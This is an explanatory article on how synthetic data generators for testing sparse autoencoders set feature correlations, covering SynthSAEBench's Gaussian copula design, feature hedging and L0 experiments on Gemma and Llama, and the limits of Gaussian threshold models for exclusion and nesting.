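# Why a correlation matrix misdescribes how features occur together in natural text

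## What is a correlation setting in synthetic feature data?

A correlation setting is the part of a synthetic data generator that controls which features tend to occur together. It is usually a matrix with one number for each pair of features, or a couple of parameters that a program uses to generate such a matrix at random. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies what the internal states of neural networks represent, use these generators to test their methods on data where they know the right answer. Nobody knows the right answer for the data they want to imitate, which is the internal activity of a language model as it processes ordinary text.

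### Features, superposition and sparse autoencoders

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a list of numbers for each token at each layer. This list is the token's activation, a vector in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Much interpretability work starts from the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a model represents each property of the input as a direction in this space. A feature is such a property, for instance "is in French", and it fires when the property is present. Under this hypothesis, the activation is the sum of the directions of all the features that fire, each multiplied by a strength. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) gives the example of the token "Canada", whose activation one would expect to be a sum of directions for concepts like "country", "North America", "starts with C"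 and "noun".

The word "feature" is harder to define than this suggests. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition*. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, but this makes "cat plus car" as much a feature as "cat". The second counts any property that humans understand, but a model may well use properties that humans don't. They tentatively chose the third, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and acknowledged that it is slightly circular. So we have no list of a language model's features, and no agreed test for what would belong on one.

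The same work explains why the features are hard to read off the activations. A space with $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to each other, but for exponentially many that are almost at right angles. A network can therefore store more features than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition. This causes interference, meaning that when one feature fires, others with similar directions appear to fire a little too. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features fired most of the time, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When features were absent 80% of the time, it stored four as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon. Superposition is practical when features fire rarely because they then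 seldom fire *together*, and so seldom interfere with each other.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that researchers train to undo superposition. It takes an activation $\mathbf{a}$, computes from it a longer list of numbers $\mathbf{f}$, most of them zero, and tries to rebuild the activation from that list:

$$\mathbf{f} = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}(\mathbf{a} - \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{a}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

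Here $W_{\text{enc}}$ and $W_{\text{dec}}$ are learned matrices, the $\mathbf{b}$ terms are learned offsets, and $\sigma$ is a function that sets most entries to zero. Each entry of $\mathbf{f}$ is a latent, and its direction is the corresponding column of $W_{\text{dec}}$. L0 can mean either the average number of active latents per sample or the average number of features that fire per sample. The training objective favors a small difference between $\mathbf{a}$ and $\hat{\mathbf{a}}$ and few active latents at once. Researchers hope that each latent will then track one feature, but the objective includes no term for features.

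Researchers can check that hope only indirectly on a real language model, because the right answer is unknown. They measure how well the autoencoder rebuilds activations, whether a simple classifier can detect a concept from a few latents, or whether another model can describe what a latent responds to. The documentation of Decode Research's *SynthSAEBench* makes the common complaint that these measures are too noisy to show whether a new type of autoencoder is better or merely different.

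Synthetic data avoids the problem. The researcher picks the feature directions and uses a correlation setting to decide which features fire in each sample. The researcher then adds up the directions of the features that fire and gives the autoencoder only the sums. Afterwards, the researcher can compare the direction of each latent with the true directions, and the samples in which it fires with the samples in which the matching feature fired.

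### How SynthSAEBench builds a sample

The most developed generator of this kind is in *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), a benchmark for comparing types of sparse autoencoder. The generator gives each of $N$ features a direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ (a vector of length 1) and a firing probability $p_i$ (the share of samples in which the feature should fire). It then builds each sample in four steps.

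It begins with a draw of $N$ correlated normal variables, one per feature:

$$\mathbf{g} \sim \mathcal{N}(\mathbf{0}, \mathbf{\Sigma})$$

Each $g_i$ on its own is a standard normal variable, with mean 0 and variance 1. The matrix $\mathbf{\Sigma}$ holds the correlations between them. Its entry $\Sigma_{ij}$ is the Gaussian correlation of features $i$ and $j$.

Next, the generator turns each normal variable into on or off by cutting it at a threshold:

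$$\tau_i = \Phi^{-1}(1 - p_i), \qquad z_i = \mathbf{1}[g_i > \tau_i]$$

$\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function, so $\tau_i$ is the point that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $p_i$. A feature that should fire in 40% of samples gets a threshold of about 0.25, and one that should fire once in 1,000 samples gets a threshold of about 3.09. The feature fires ($z_i = 1$) when its normal variable exceeds its threshold. At this stage, every feature fires at its chosen rate regardless of the matrix, which affects only which features fire together. If all the correlations are zero, the features fire independently. Statisticians call this construction a Gaussian copula.

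The features that fire then receive a strength:

$$c_i = z_i \cdot \text{ReLU}(\mu_i + \sigma_i \epsilon_i), \qquad \epsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1)$$

ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ set the typical strength of feature $i$ and its spread. Finally the generator sums the directions and adds a constant offset $\mathbf{b}$:

$$\mathbf{a} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i \mathbf{d}_i + \mathbf{b}$$

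The vector $\mathbf{a}$ represents a language model's activation at one token. The generator draws a new $\mathbf{g}$ for each sample, independently of the previous ones.

### Rank and scale

The benchmark has 16,384 features, which makes about 134 million pairs. Nobody sets that many correlations by hand, and sampling from a full matrix of that size would be slow. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use a low-rank matrix instead:

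$$\mathbf{\Sigma} = \mathbf{F}\mathbf{F}^{\top} + \text{diag}(\boldsymbol{\delta})$$

For each sample, the generator draws $r$ shared normal variables, called factors, and computes every $g_i$ as a weighted sum of these factors plus noise private to feature $i$. The weights of feature $i$ are row $i$ of the matrix $\mathbf{F}$, and $\delta_i$ is the variance of its private noise, chosen so that $g_i$ has a total variance of 1. Features with similar weights are positively correlated, and features with opposite weights are negatively correlated. The number of factors $r$ is the rank of $\mathbf{F}$.

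The weights themselves are random. The program draws each one from a normal distribution and multiplies it by a number $s$, the correlation scale:

$$F_{ij} \sim s \cdot \mathcal{N}(0, 1)$$

Rank and scale are the only two numbers that a user chooses, and the standard benchmark sets them to 25 and 0.1. The size of the resulting correlations follows from a short calculation. The Gaussian correlation of features $i$ and $j$ is the sum of 25 products $F_{ik}F_{jk}$, one per factor. Each product has mean 0 and standard deviation $s^2 = 0.01$, and the products are independent, so their sum has standard deviation

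$$s^2\sqrt{r} = 0.01 \times 5 = 0.05.$$

About 95% of pairs therefore have a Gaussian correlation between −0.1 and 0.1, and about half of all pairs have a negative one. On average, the factors account for $r s^2 = 25\%$ of the variance of each $g_i$, and private noise accounts for the rest.

There is a ceiling on all this which is easy to miss. If the weights of any feature grow so large that less than 1% of its variance remains for private noise, the program shrinks the whole matrix $\mathbf{F}$ until that feature fits. With 16,384 features and rank 25, the formulas imply that this starts to happen at a scale of roughly 0.125. Beyond that point a larger scale changes nothing, because the shrinking cancels it, and the standard deviation of the Gaussian correlations stays near 0.08. (This ceiling and the 0.05 above are both derived from the published formulas.)

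### Nesting and exclusion come afterwards

SynthSAEBench uses a separate stage, in addition to the correlation matrix, to handle relations such as "golden retriever" implying "dog" or a single animal not being both a dog and a bird. This stage comes after the thresholds are applied to determine which features would fire.

This stage arranges some of the features in trees. A child feature keeps its strength only if its parent fires:

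$$c_{\text{child}} \leftarrow c_{\text{child}} \cdot \mathbf{1}[c_{\text{parent}} > 0]$$

If several children of one parent would fire in the same sample, the program keeps one at random and switches off the rest. It then multiplies that child's strength by the ratio of its parent's strength to the parent's average, so that a strong "dog" comes with a strong "golden retriever".

Both rules remove firings, so the generator compensates by drawing children more often in the first place. Suppose a parent should fire in 10% of samples and each of its four children in 1%. The generator multiplies each child's probability by 10, since nine out of ten of its firings would occur when the parent isn't firing. It then multiplies by 1.3 to make up for firings lost to the three siblings, and uses the resulting 13% as the child's firing probability at the threshold. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe the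 correction as approximate. It assumes that siblings fire independently before the exclusion step, which the correlation matrix makes slightly false.

In the standard configuration, SynthSAEBench-16k, 10,880 features belong to trees. The other 5,504 are outside the trees, so the correlation matrix is their only source of dependence.

| Setting | Value in SynthSAEBench-16k |
|---|---|
| Features | 16,384 |
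| Dimensions of the activation | 768 |
| Firing probabilities | power law with exponent 0.5, from 0.4 down to 0.0005 |
| Features firing per sample (L0) | about 34 on average |
| Correlation matrix | random, rank 25, scale 0.1 |
| Trees | 128, with four children per node and three levels below the root |
| Exclusion | among all siblings |
| Mean firing strength | from 5.0 for the most frequent feature to 4.0 for the rarest |

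With more than 21 features per dimension, superposition is heavy. The average feature has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with another feature. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features would overlap about as much in a model the size of Gemma-2-2b, a small language model from Google. They recommend training autoencoders with 4,096 latents on this data, a quarter of the number of features, because they expect autoencoders for real language models to have too few latents as well.

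### What a correlation of 0.05 amounts to

A Gaussian correlation describes two normal variables that never appear in the data. What an autoencoder encounters is features that fire or stay silent, and for those there are two more direct measures. Write $p_{ij}$ for the share of samples in which features $i$ and $j$ both fire. The lift is the ratio of this share to what independence would give:

$$\text{lift} = \frac{p_{ij}}{p_i\,p_j}$$

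The firing correlation, which statisticians also call the phi coefficient, is the ordinary correlation between the two on/off variables:

$$\phi = \frac{p_{ij} - p_i\,p_j}{\sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)\,p_j(1-p_j)}}$$

Take two features outside the trees, so that no later step alters them. Each fires once in 1,000 samples, and their Gaussian correlation is 0.05, a typical positive value for the benchmark. If they were independent, they would fire together once in a million samples. To get the actual rate one computes the probability that two normal variables with correlation 0.05 both exceed 3.09, which is about 1.72 in a million. The lift is therefore about 1.7. The firing correlation is

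$$\phi \approx \frac{0.00000172 - 0.000001}{0.001 \times 0.999} \approx 0.0007.$$

These figures, like the others in this example, are derived from the formulas and do not come from a measurement of the benchmark's output.

The firing correlation is about 70 times smaller than the number in the matrix. In the 200 million samples recommended for training an autoencoder, each of these features fires about 200,000 times, and the two fire together about 344 times, compared with 200 if they were independent. For a pair with a Gaussian correlation of −0.05, the lift is about 0.55, so the two features still fire together, but less often than if they were independent.

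These figures don't hold for features with other firing probabilities. Two features that each fire in 40% of samples, with the same Gaussian correlation of 0.05, have a lift of only about 1.05 but a firing correlation of about 0.03. "Correlation 0.05" therefore doesn't fully describe how two features fire together, and anyone who compares a synthetic data set with text first has to check which of the three measures a number refers to.

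### Where the practice comes from

Correlated synthetic features are about as old as sparse autoencoders for language models. A 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues included a section on correlated and anticorrelated features. Later that year, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge published an interim report that helped establish the sparse autoencoder as a tool for extracting features from superposition. They first tested it on synthetic data with 512 features, each a random direction in 256 dimensions, and an average of five features firing per sample.

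Their way of choosing which features fire resembles the later benchmark's. They drew one random covariance matrix and used it for every sample. For each sample, they drew correlated normal variables, one per feature, and used the standard normal cumulative distribution to convert each to a number between 0 and 1. They made these numbers decay exponentially with the feature's index, so that some features were more common than others, and rescaled them to get five firings on average. They then used the results as probabilities in a separate random draw for each feature. This last draw weakens the correlation between features, because two features with identical normal variables can still fire at different times. Under a threshold, two such features would always fire together if they were equally frequent.

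The autoencoder recovered the synthetic features well. Results on a small language model were less clear, and the diagnostics that had pointed to the right settings on synthetic data looked different. The Conjecture team listed possible reasons, including that they had not captured the important statistical properties of real activations and "didn't explore different levels of feature correlations". Sharkey, Braun and Millidge replaced the exponential decay of frequencies with a power law in *Minor sparse coding update*, a set of slides on further work from early 2023. The slides still list the correlation structure of real features as an open question among the next steps.

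By 2025 researchers were using correlation to provoke specific failures. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used it to provoke a form of hedging, in which latents mix in parts of correlated features. They built a model with five features in 20 dimensions. Each feature fired in 40% of samples, and they correlated one with the other four, positively in one run and negatively in the next. A correlation matrix that small can be written by hand, but for a larger model, with 50 features in 100 dimensions and firing probabilities from 0.345 down to 0.05, they went back to a randomly generated one.

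Kurochkin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders*, chose a matrix made of blocks, so that features came in correlated groups. They generated sparse activations first and then mixed them with a factor of the matrix, so the matrix blended the strengths of features rather than determining, through a threshold, which ones fired. They chose blocks to suit the autoencoder they were testing, whose latents also come in groups. They present the experiment as a sanity check, and it seems right to give it no more weight than that.

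Shared software has since adopted the practice. Decode Research's *Training SAEs on Synthetic Data*, a guide to the toolkit for small models, lets the user choose the share of feature pairs that are uncorrelated, the share of the remaining correlations that are positive, and the range of their strengths. Its example has 16 features and correlation strengths between 0.3 and 0.8, far above the typical 0.05 in SynthSAEBench-16k, but researchers describe both as "correlated features" when they cite results.

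*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses SynthSAEBench's standard model as ground truth for checking other metrics. The method is to train autoencoders on the synthetic data, score them with a metric designed for language models, and check whether the score tracks their true quality. A flaw in how the synthetic features occur together could therefore affect which metrics are chosen for real models, as well as how autoencoders are ranked.

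### Three separate faults

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call the correlations and hierarchy in their generator simplified approximations, and say they don't know what level of correlation to set without knowing a language model's true features. A critic could say more strongly that the correlations are unrealistic, but that objection combines three complaints that need different fixes.

One complaint about SynthSAEBench is that its correlation matrix is random. In text, "mentions a judge" and "mentions a verdict" occur together because trials involve both. In SynthSAEBench, the features have no meaning, and random weights determine the correlation between each pair. A researcher could instead estimate how features occur together in text, as far as autoencoders or labelled data reveal it, and choose the matrix to match. If this changes a conclusion about some method, the random correlations were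 the problem and the rest of the generator can stay.

Another limitation applies to every correlation matrix used with a Gaussian threshold, even the one that best fits text. The matrix holds one number per pair of features. Once those numbers and the firing probabilities are set, the normal distribution determines everything else, including how often any three or thirty features fire together. If groups of features in text behave differently, no choice of matrix will reproduce them. Reproducing them requires an extra stage, like the trees in SynthSAEBench, or a different kind of model for joint firing.

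The last problem is that the generator draws each sample independently, and a perfect replacement for the matrix and the threshold would not fix it. Tokens in natural text come in documents, so if one token is in French, the next one very probably is too, and so is one three paragraphs later. Without documents, the generator could match the frequency of every combination of features within single tokens and still scatter individual French tokens among the English ones.

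## What have correlation settings taught about sparse autoencoders?

Correlation settings have been useful so far. Researchers made features fire together more or less often than chance, changed nothing else, and found that a sparse autoencoder learns wrong directions if it has too few latents, or if it has enough but too few may fire at once. They then looked for both problems in autoencoders trained on language models and found signs of them. Both problems can appear without topics, documents or nested concepts. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call their benchmark a lower-bound test for a similar reason. An autoencoder that fails on data built from linear feature directions is unlikely to work on a real model, where features may not take that form.

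### Two features and one latent

The smallest example comes from Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*. They placed two features at right angles in a space of 50 dimensions and gave each a strength of exactly 1. Feature 1 fires in 25% of samples. An autoencoder with a single latent can track only one of them. Ideally it would track feature 1, the more frequent one, and ignore feature 2. They varied how often feature 2 fires with and without feature 1:

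| Case | Feature 2 fires when feature 1 fires | Feature 2 fires when feature 1 is silent | Firing correlation | What the latent learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 20% | 0 | feature 1 alone |
| Positive | 20% | 10% | 0.13 | feature 1 plus some of feature 2 |
| Negative | 10% | 20% | −0.11 | feature 1 minus some of feature 2 |

(The firing correlations follow from the probabilities.) This mixing is called hedging. The correlations that produce it are weak. A negative correlation has the odder effect, because the latent's direction ends up containing the opposite of a concept.

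A stronger sparsity penalty helps only when the correlation is positive. The autoencoder's L1 penalty adds the sum of the latents' values, times a coefficient, to the training loss. With positive correlation, the latent mixed in feature 2 at a coefficient of 0.001 but not at 0.1. Chanin and colleagues explain that a latent with a positive part of feature 2 fires slightly more often, which the penalty discourages. A negative part doesn't make the latent fire more, so raising the penalty had no effect on it.

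### Why squared error rewards mixing

A short calculation, which is not in the paper, shows where the incentive comes from. Suppose the latent fires exactly when feature 1 does, with a value of 1. Let its direction be $\mathbf{d}_1 + \varepsilon\,\mathbf{d}_2$, and let the decoder's constant offset add $b\,\mathbf{d}_2$ to every reconstruction. The autoencoder's guess for feature 2 is then $b$ when the latent is silent and $b + \varepsilon$ when it fires. Squared error is smallest when each guess equals the average of feature 2 in those samples, so

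$$b = P(2 \mid \text{not } 1), \qquad \varepsilon = P(2 \mid 1) - P(2 \mid \text{not } 1) = \frac{p_{12} - p_1 p_2}{p_1(1-p_1)}.$$

In the independent case this gives $\varepsilon = 0$ and $b = 0.2$. That matches the experiment, in which the offset picked up feature 2 with a size of 0.2. In the positive case $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, and in the negative case −0.1. The gain is tiny. Mixing lowers the squared error on feature 2 from about 0.109 to 0.1075 in the positive case, less than 2%. But without a strong sparsity penalty nothing pushes the other way, so training takes it. (The calculation leaves out the penalty, and also the possibility that the latent starts to respond to feature 2 itself.)

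The formula contains only the two firing probabilities and the rate at which the two features fire together. The same holds for larger autoencoders, as long as each latent fires exactly when its feature does. Finding the best decoder is then a linear regression of the missing features on the tracked ones, which depends only on variances and covariances, so it doesn't matter how often three features fire together. Accurate pairwise rates are enough to answer this question, which is probably the best argument for describing co-occurrence with a matrix.

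When Chanin and colleagues gave the autoencoder two latents instead of one, it recovered both features perfectly, whether the correlation was positive or negative, even with the weak penalty. The second latent now accounts for feature 2, so mixing part of feature 2 into the first latent no longer helps, and it would cause an error when feature 1 fires alone.

### Measuring hedging in Gemma

Chanin and colleagues also looked for hedging in language models. They reasoned that if existing latents contain parts of features that have no latent of their own, then adding latents should pull those parts out. They took a trained autoencoder with $L$ latents, added $N = 64$ new ones and continued training. They also continued training the original on the same tokens, so that the new latents would be the only difference between the two. Write $\boldsymbol{\delta}_i$ for the difference between the directions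 of latent $i$ in the two autoencoders. The hedging degree is

$$h = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\Big(\lVert \text{Proj}(\boldsymbol{\delta}_i, W_{\text{new}})\rVert - \lVert \text{Proj}(\boldsymbol{\delta}_i, W_{\text{rand}})\rVert\Big),$$

where the first term is the length of the part of $\boldsymbol{\delta}_i$ that lies in the space spanned by the new latents, and the second is the same for 64 random directions. A positive value means that the old latents changed along the new ones by more than chance. The measure uses the decoder only, because absorption, a separate failure, shows up in the encoder.

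They trained autoencoders with between 128 and 65,536 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, using 250 million tokens before the extension and 250 million after it. The hedging degree was far higher in narrow autoencoders, especially those with 4,096 latents or fewer. It fell as the width grew but was still above zero at 65,536. A very low L0 also raised it in some autoencoders, though much less than a small width did.

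This evidence is decent but has some weak spots. Adding 64 latents increases a width of 128 by half but a width of 65,536 by only 0.1%, so we would expect narrow autoencoders to reorganize more under almost any explanation. The random directions are also an easy baseline to beat, because a language model's activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Both the old latents' changes and the new latents probably align with those high-variance directions more than random directions do.

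Hedging occurs with nested features too, so we can't tell from the measurement on Gemma how much of it comes from plain correlation. In the paper's case study, the researchers added one latent to an autoencoder with 8,192, and the new latent responded to CSS files linked in web pages. The old latent that lost the largest part of the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used for linking CSS among other things. The "rel" feature looks like a general concept, and the CSS feature looks like a special case of it.

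### Too few latents firing at once

*Sparse but Wrong* (ICML 2026) shows that an autoencoder can have a latent for every feature and still mix the features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso mostly used BatchTopK autoencoders, which keep only the largest latent values in each batch, so the researcher sets L0 directly. In their five-feature model, the true L0 was 2, and feature 0 had a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which were uncorrelated with one another.

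With an L0 of 2, the autoencoder learned all five features. With an L0 of 1.8, training moved it away from the correct solution, where the researchers had started it. The latents for features 1 to 4 each took on a positive component of feature 0, but no component of each other. With a correlation of −0.4, the component of feature 0 was negative. When the researchers varied the correlation from −0.5 to 0.5, the mixing had the same sign as the correlation and grew with its magnitude, and there was none at zero. Below an L0 of 1.7, the latents hardly resembled the features.

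For the 50-feature model, the paper gives a true L0 of 11, although the listed firing probabilities add up to about 9.9. At an L0 of 11, the autoencoder learned the true features. At 18, it mixed some of them but still learned many correctly. At 5, every latent was wrong to some degree, and the latents for frequent features were the worst.

The researchers then built an autoencoder with the correct directions by hand, restricted it to an L0 of 5, and compared it with the trained one on 100,000 samples. The correct dictionary had a mean squared error of 4.88, while the trained one, which was wrong, had 2.73. Researchers usually compare types of autoencoder by plotting reconstruction error against L0 and preferring the lower curve. At any L0 below the true one, this would lead them to prefer the wrong dictionary.

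The damage is also hard to repair later in training. Autoencoders that started with an L0 of 20 and moved down to 11 ended with the correct features, but those that started at 2 and moved up to 11 kept many wrong ones.

### A theorem that explains only half of it

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that an L0 below the true one makes the correct dictionary unstable. Take features at right angles, one latent for each, and a limit of $K$ active latents per sample. Now tilt latent $i$ slightly towards feature $j$, by an amount $\varepsilon$. The expected squared error changes at the rate

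$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{d\varepsilon}\Big|_{\varepsilon=0} = -2\,P(A)\;\mathbb{E}[m_i m_j \mid A],$$

where $A$ is the event that latent $i$ fires and feature $j$ is present but the limit shuts out latent $j$, and $m_i$ and $m_j$ are the strengths of the two features. The rate is negative whenever $A$ can happen, so tilting reduces the error and the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum.

But strengths are positive, so the theorem predicts positive mixing for every pair that meets this condition, including independent and negatively correlated pairs. In the experiments, there was no mixing at zero correlation and negative mixing at negative correlation. According to a remark after the proof, correlation determines the sign, but the formula doesn't include that dependence.

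The likely explanation is that the theorem assumes an autoencoder without offsets and a limit that applies to each sample separately. The autoencoders in the experiments have offsets, and BatchTopK applies its limit to a whole batch. An offset can supply the average amount of feature $j$ that goes missing, as it did in the model with two features. Latent $i$ then gains from mixing only if its firing carries information about whether more or less than that average is missing. Its firing carries almost no such information when the limit is batch-wide and the features are independent.

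The type of sparsity limit also affects how much a correlation matrix can explain. A strict limit on the number of active latents per sample keeps latent $j$ inactive when enough *other* features are strong in that sample. Whether this happens depends on how many features fire at once, not only on which pairs fire together.

### The check on Gemma

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso needed a sign of mixing that they could compute without the true features, so they used the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of latent directions. The directions become more similar when many latents contain part of the same feature. In the 50-feature model, this average was lowest at the true L0.

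They then trained autoencoders with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2b and on Llama-3.2-1b, a small model from Meta, at many values of L0. In both models, the similarity rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Sparse probing, which tests how well a few latents detect a concept, gave its best average results across more than 100 tasks at about the same L0. Most of the public autoencoders they surveyed have an L0 below 100.

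The agreement is encouraging because probing uses labelled concepts and the similarity measure doesn't. But it doesn't show that correlated features cause the worse probing results at low L0. An autoencoder with a low L0 also has fewer latents to represent each token, and that alone might hurt probing. On layer 5 of Gemma, the similarity curve had a long flat stretch instead of a clear minimum. The researchers recommend the measure for ruling out L0 values that are clearly too low, not for finding the best one. At an L0 of 750 on layer 12, they saw signs that the value was too high for some latents and too low for others.

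Even on synthetic data, there may be no single correct L0. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a result from *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* that the L0 giving the most accurate directions differs from the one giving the most accurate firings.

### Why correlation alone doesn't prevent recovery

In both sets of experiments, the autoencoder recovered correlated features once it had enough latents and the right L0. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) offers a theory of why. It covers an idealized autoencoder with an L1 penalty and an unrestricted encoder, and gives a condition that the latents of any optimal solution must meet. Independent features meet this condition, and so do many dependent ones. Two features meet it if each still covers its full range of values while the other is off.

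For two on/off features that each fire in less than half of all samples, the condition means that each must sometimes fire without the other, and both must sometimes be silent. A feature that never fires without its parent therefore fails. How often each case occurs makes no difference, so two features with a firing correlation of 0.9 can still pass. Dorrell tested the condition on an autoencoder for GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, and found no violation among 14 million pairs of latents. The condition is necessary for an optimum, but it doesn't guarantee that training will find the true features.

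The theory also covers features that have no latent. A stronger sparsity penalty makes it easier for the autoencoder to leave such a feature out entirely instead of mixing it into other latents. This fits the finding that positive hedging disappeared when the penalty coefficient rose from 0.001 to 0.1.

A sparse autoencoder with enough latents and the right L0 can still fail to recover the true features, even when those features are uncorrelated. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Korznikov and colleagues with 3,200 features, generated without correlation, in 100 dimensions. The autoencoders had 3,200 latents and matching sparsity. When all features were equally frequent, BatchTopK autoencoders explained about 67% of the variance, but only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. In a similar setting, another type of autoencoder recovered 99.9%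 of the directions.

When feature directions overlap heavily, several sparse combinations of features can produce the same activation, and even a perfect training method may be unable to identify the right one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, calls this a "stubborn issue" for sparse autoencoders. The models in *Sparse but Wrong* mostly avoid it because their main versions have more dimensions than features.

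### A limit on co-occurrence

How much co-occurrence can a method tolerate if it has to work with overlapping directions? Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, give a mathematical answer for one setting. They assume $n$ features, with at most a small constant number $s$ firing in any sample and with directions that overlap only slightly. Co-occurrence enters through one quantity:

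$$\rho_2 = \max_{i \neq j} \frac{\text{number of samples in which } i \text{ and } j \text{ both fire}}{\text{number of samples in which } i \text{ fires}}$$

Over all ordered pairs of features, $\rho_2$ is the largest share of one feature's samples in which the other also fires. This equals the largest value of lift times $p_j$. The condition is that $\rho_2$ is much smaller than $1/\sqrt{n}$.

They prove that, under this and some further conditions, the data determine the feature directions, except for their order and length and the possibility of splitting a feature into several. They also prove that a simplified version of their training algorithm finds every feature if the directions are random, the autoencoder is wide enough, and the features don't differ too much in frequency.

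Chen and colleagues also ran a simulation with 256 features in 48 dimensions, 2,048 latents and three features per sample. The share of features recovered fell sharply as $\rho_2$ approached $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 1/16 here, or about 6%. They therefore regard $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the critical threshold for their algorithm.

Sparse autoencoders can recover features that occur together more often than the $1/\sqrt{n}$ limit allows, so the limit isn't a general threshold for them. In the 50-feature model of *Sparse but Wrong*, the limit is about 0.14. The most frequent feature fires in 34.5% of samples, so it also fires in about 34.5% of the samples where any independent feature fires. The autoencoder still recovered all 50 features at the right L0. The theorems give conditions that guarantee recovery, but they don't establish what happens when those conditions aren't met.

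Most of the interesting data don't meet the condition. For the 16,384 features of SynthSAEBench, the limit is 1/128, or about 0.8%, but the most frequent feature fires in 40% of samples. Text can't meet the condition either. A rare feature such as "mentions a harpsichord" shares a large part of its tokens with common features such as "is a noun", and because $\rho_2$ is a maximum, one such pair is enough to violate the condition.

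### Toy features fire too often

The features in these experiments fire in 5% to 40% of samples. Very few features in a language model seem to fire that often. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the best probing results on Gemma at an L0 of about 200, where the average latent fires on 0.6% of tokens. In an autoencoder that Chen and colleagues trained on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the units with the most distinct responses fired on roughly 1%. Dorrell discusses latents that fire on 10% to 50% of tokens as an oddity that needs explaining. Latents are an imperfect guide to features, but the error would have to be very large to explain this difference.

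The gap affects how much mixing to expect. *Sparse but Wrong* suggests that a latent for French poetry might contain a negative part of "Harry Potter", because the two don't occur together. In the calculation for a single latent, the negative part can't be much larger than the missing feature's own firing probability, because that probability can't fall below zero. If "Harry Potter" fires once in 1,000 tokens, the negative part is at most about 0.001, compared with 0.1 in the model with two features. But a real autoencoder may miss many such features, and their small parts could add up to a noticeable error in a latent's direction. Models with two, five or 50 features are too small to test this.

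## What can a Gaussian threshold model not express?

Even a correlation matrix fitted to text, rather than drawn at random, would represent exclusion, nesting, rare features, and groups of three or more features poorly. The facts about normal variables that explain this are old, and several come from insurance and finance. Except where a source is named, their application to features and the numerical examples are new and calculated from the generator's formulas.

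As before, feature $i$ fires when its normal variable $g_i$ exceeds its threshold $\tau_i$. The Gaussian correlation of two features is $\rho$.

### Exclusion

When $\rho$ is strictly between −1 and 1, the joint density of $g_1$ and $g_2$ is positive everywhere in the plane. Both therefore exceed their thresholds with positive probability, so the two features sometimes fire together. At $\rho = -1$, $g_2$ equals $-g_1$, and the features never fire together if their firing probabilities sum to at most 1.

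This limitation hardly matters for a single pair of features. At $\rho = -0.5$, two features that each fire in 10% of samples fire together in about 0.07% of them, compared with 1% if they were independent. A more negative correlation can bring the rate as close to zero as needed.

A Gaussian threshold model cannot make three features all exclude one another. If $g_2 = -g_1$ and $g_3 = -g_1$, then $g_2 = g_3$, so $g_2$ and $g_3$ have a correlation of +1, and features 2 and 3 fire together as often as possible. *Extremal Dependence Concepts* (2015) credits the general result for continuous variables to a 1959 paper by Dall'Aglio. But any number of on/off features can exclude one another if their probabilities sum to at most 1, as Mohammed (2026) explains in *Joint Exclusivity*, just as lottery tickets do when there is a single winner.

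The limit for a group of $k$ features follows from the variance of a sum. If every pair has the same correlation $\rho$, then

$$0 \le \text{Var}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{k} g_i\Big) = k + k(k-1)\rho, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \rho \ge -\frac{1}{k-1}.$$

This proof appears in *Sums of Possibly Associated Bernoulli Variables* (2014). If the correlations differ, the same inequality holds for their average.

If every sample is in one of ten equally common languages, exactly one of the ten language features should fire in each sample. The lowest correlation that all pairs of the model's Gaussian variables can share is −1/9. At that value, any two features still fire together in 0.69% of samples, compared with 1% under independence and 0% under exclusion. The number of language features that fire per sample should have a variance of 0, but its variance is 0.62, compared with 0.9 under independence.

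Making the correlations unequal doesn't reduce joint firing. The rate of joint firing rises with $\rho$, and its slope is the joint density at the two thresholds. For equally frequent features that fire in less than about a third of samples, this slope also grows with $\rho$, so the rate is a convex function of $\rho$. Spreading the correlations around a fixed average can therefore only increase total joint firing. For example, suppose the ten languages form five pairs of perfect opposites, and the pairs are independent of each other. The average correlation is again −1/9, but two languages now fire together in 0.89% of samples on average.

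The model fits larger groups of mutually exclusive features less well. With 100 language features that each fire 1% of the time, the lowest possible average correlation is about −0.01, and even the best matrix produces 93% as many joint firings as independence would.

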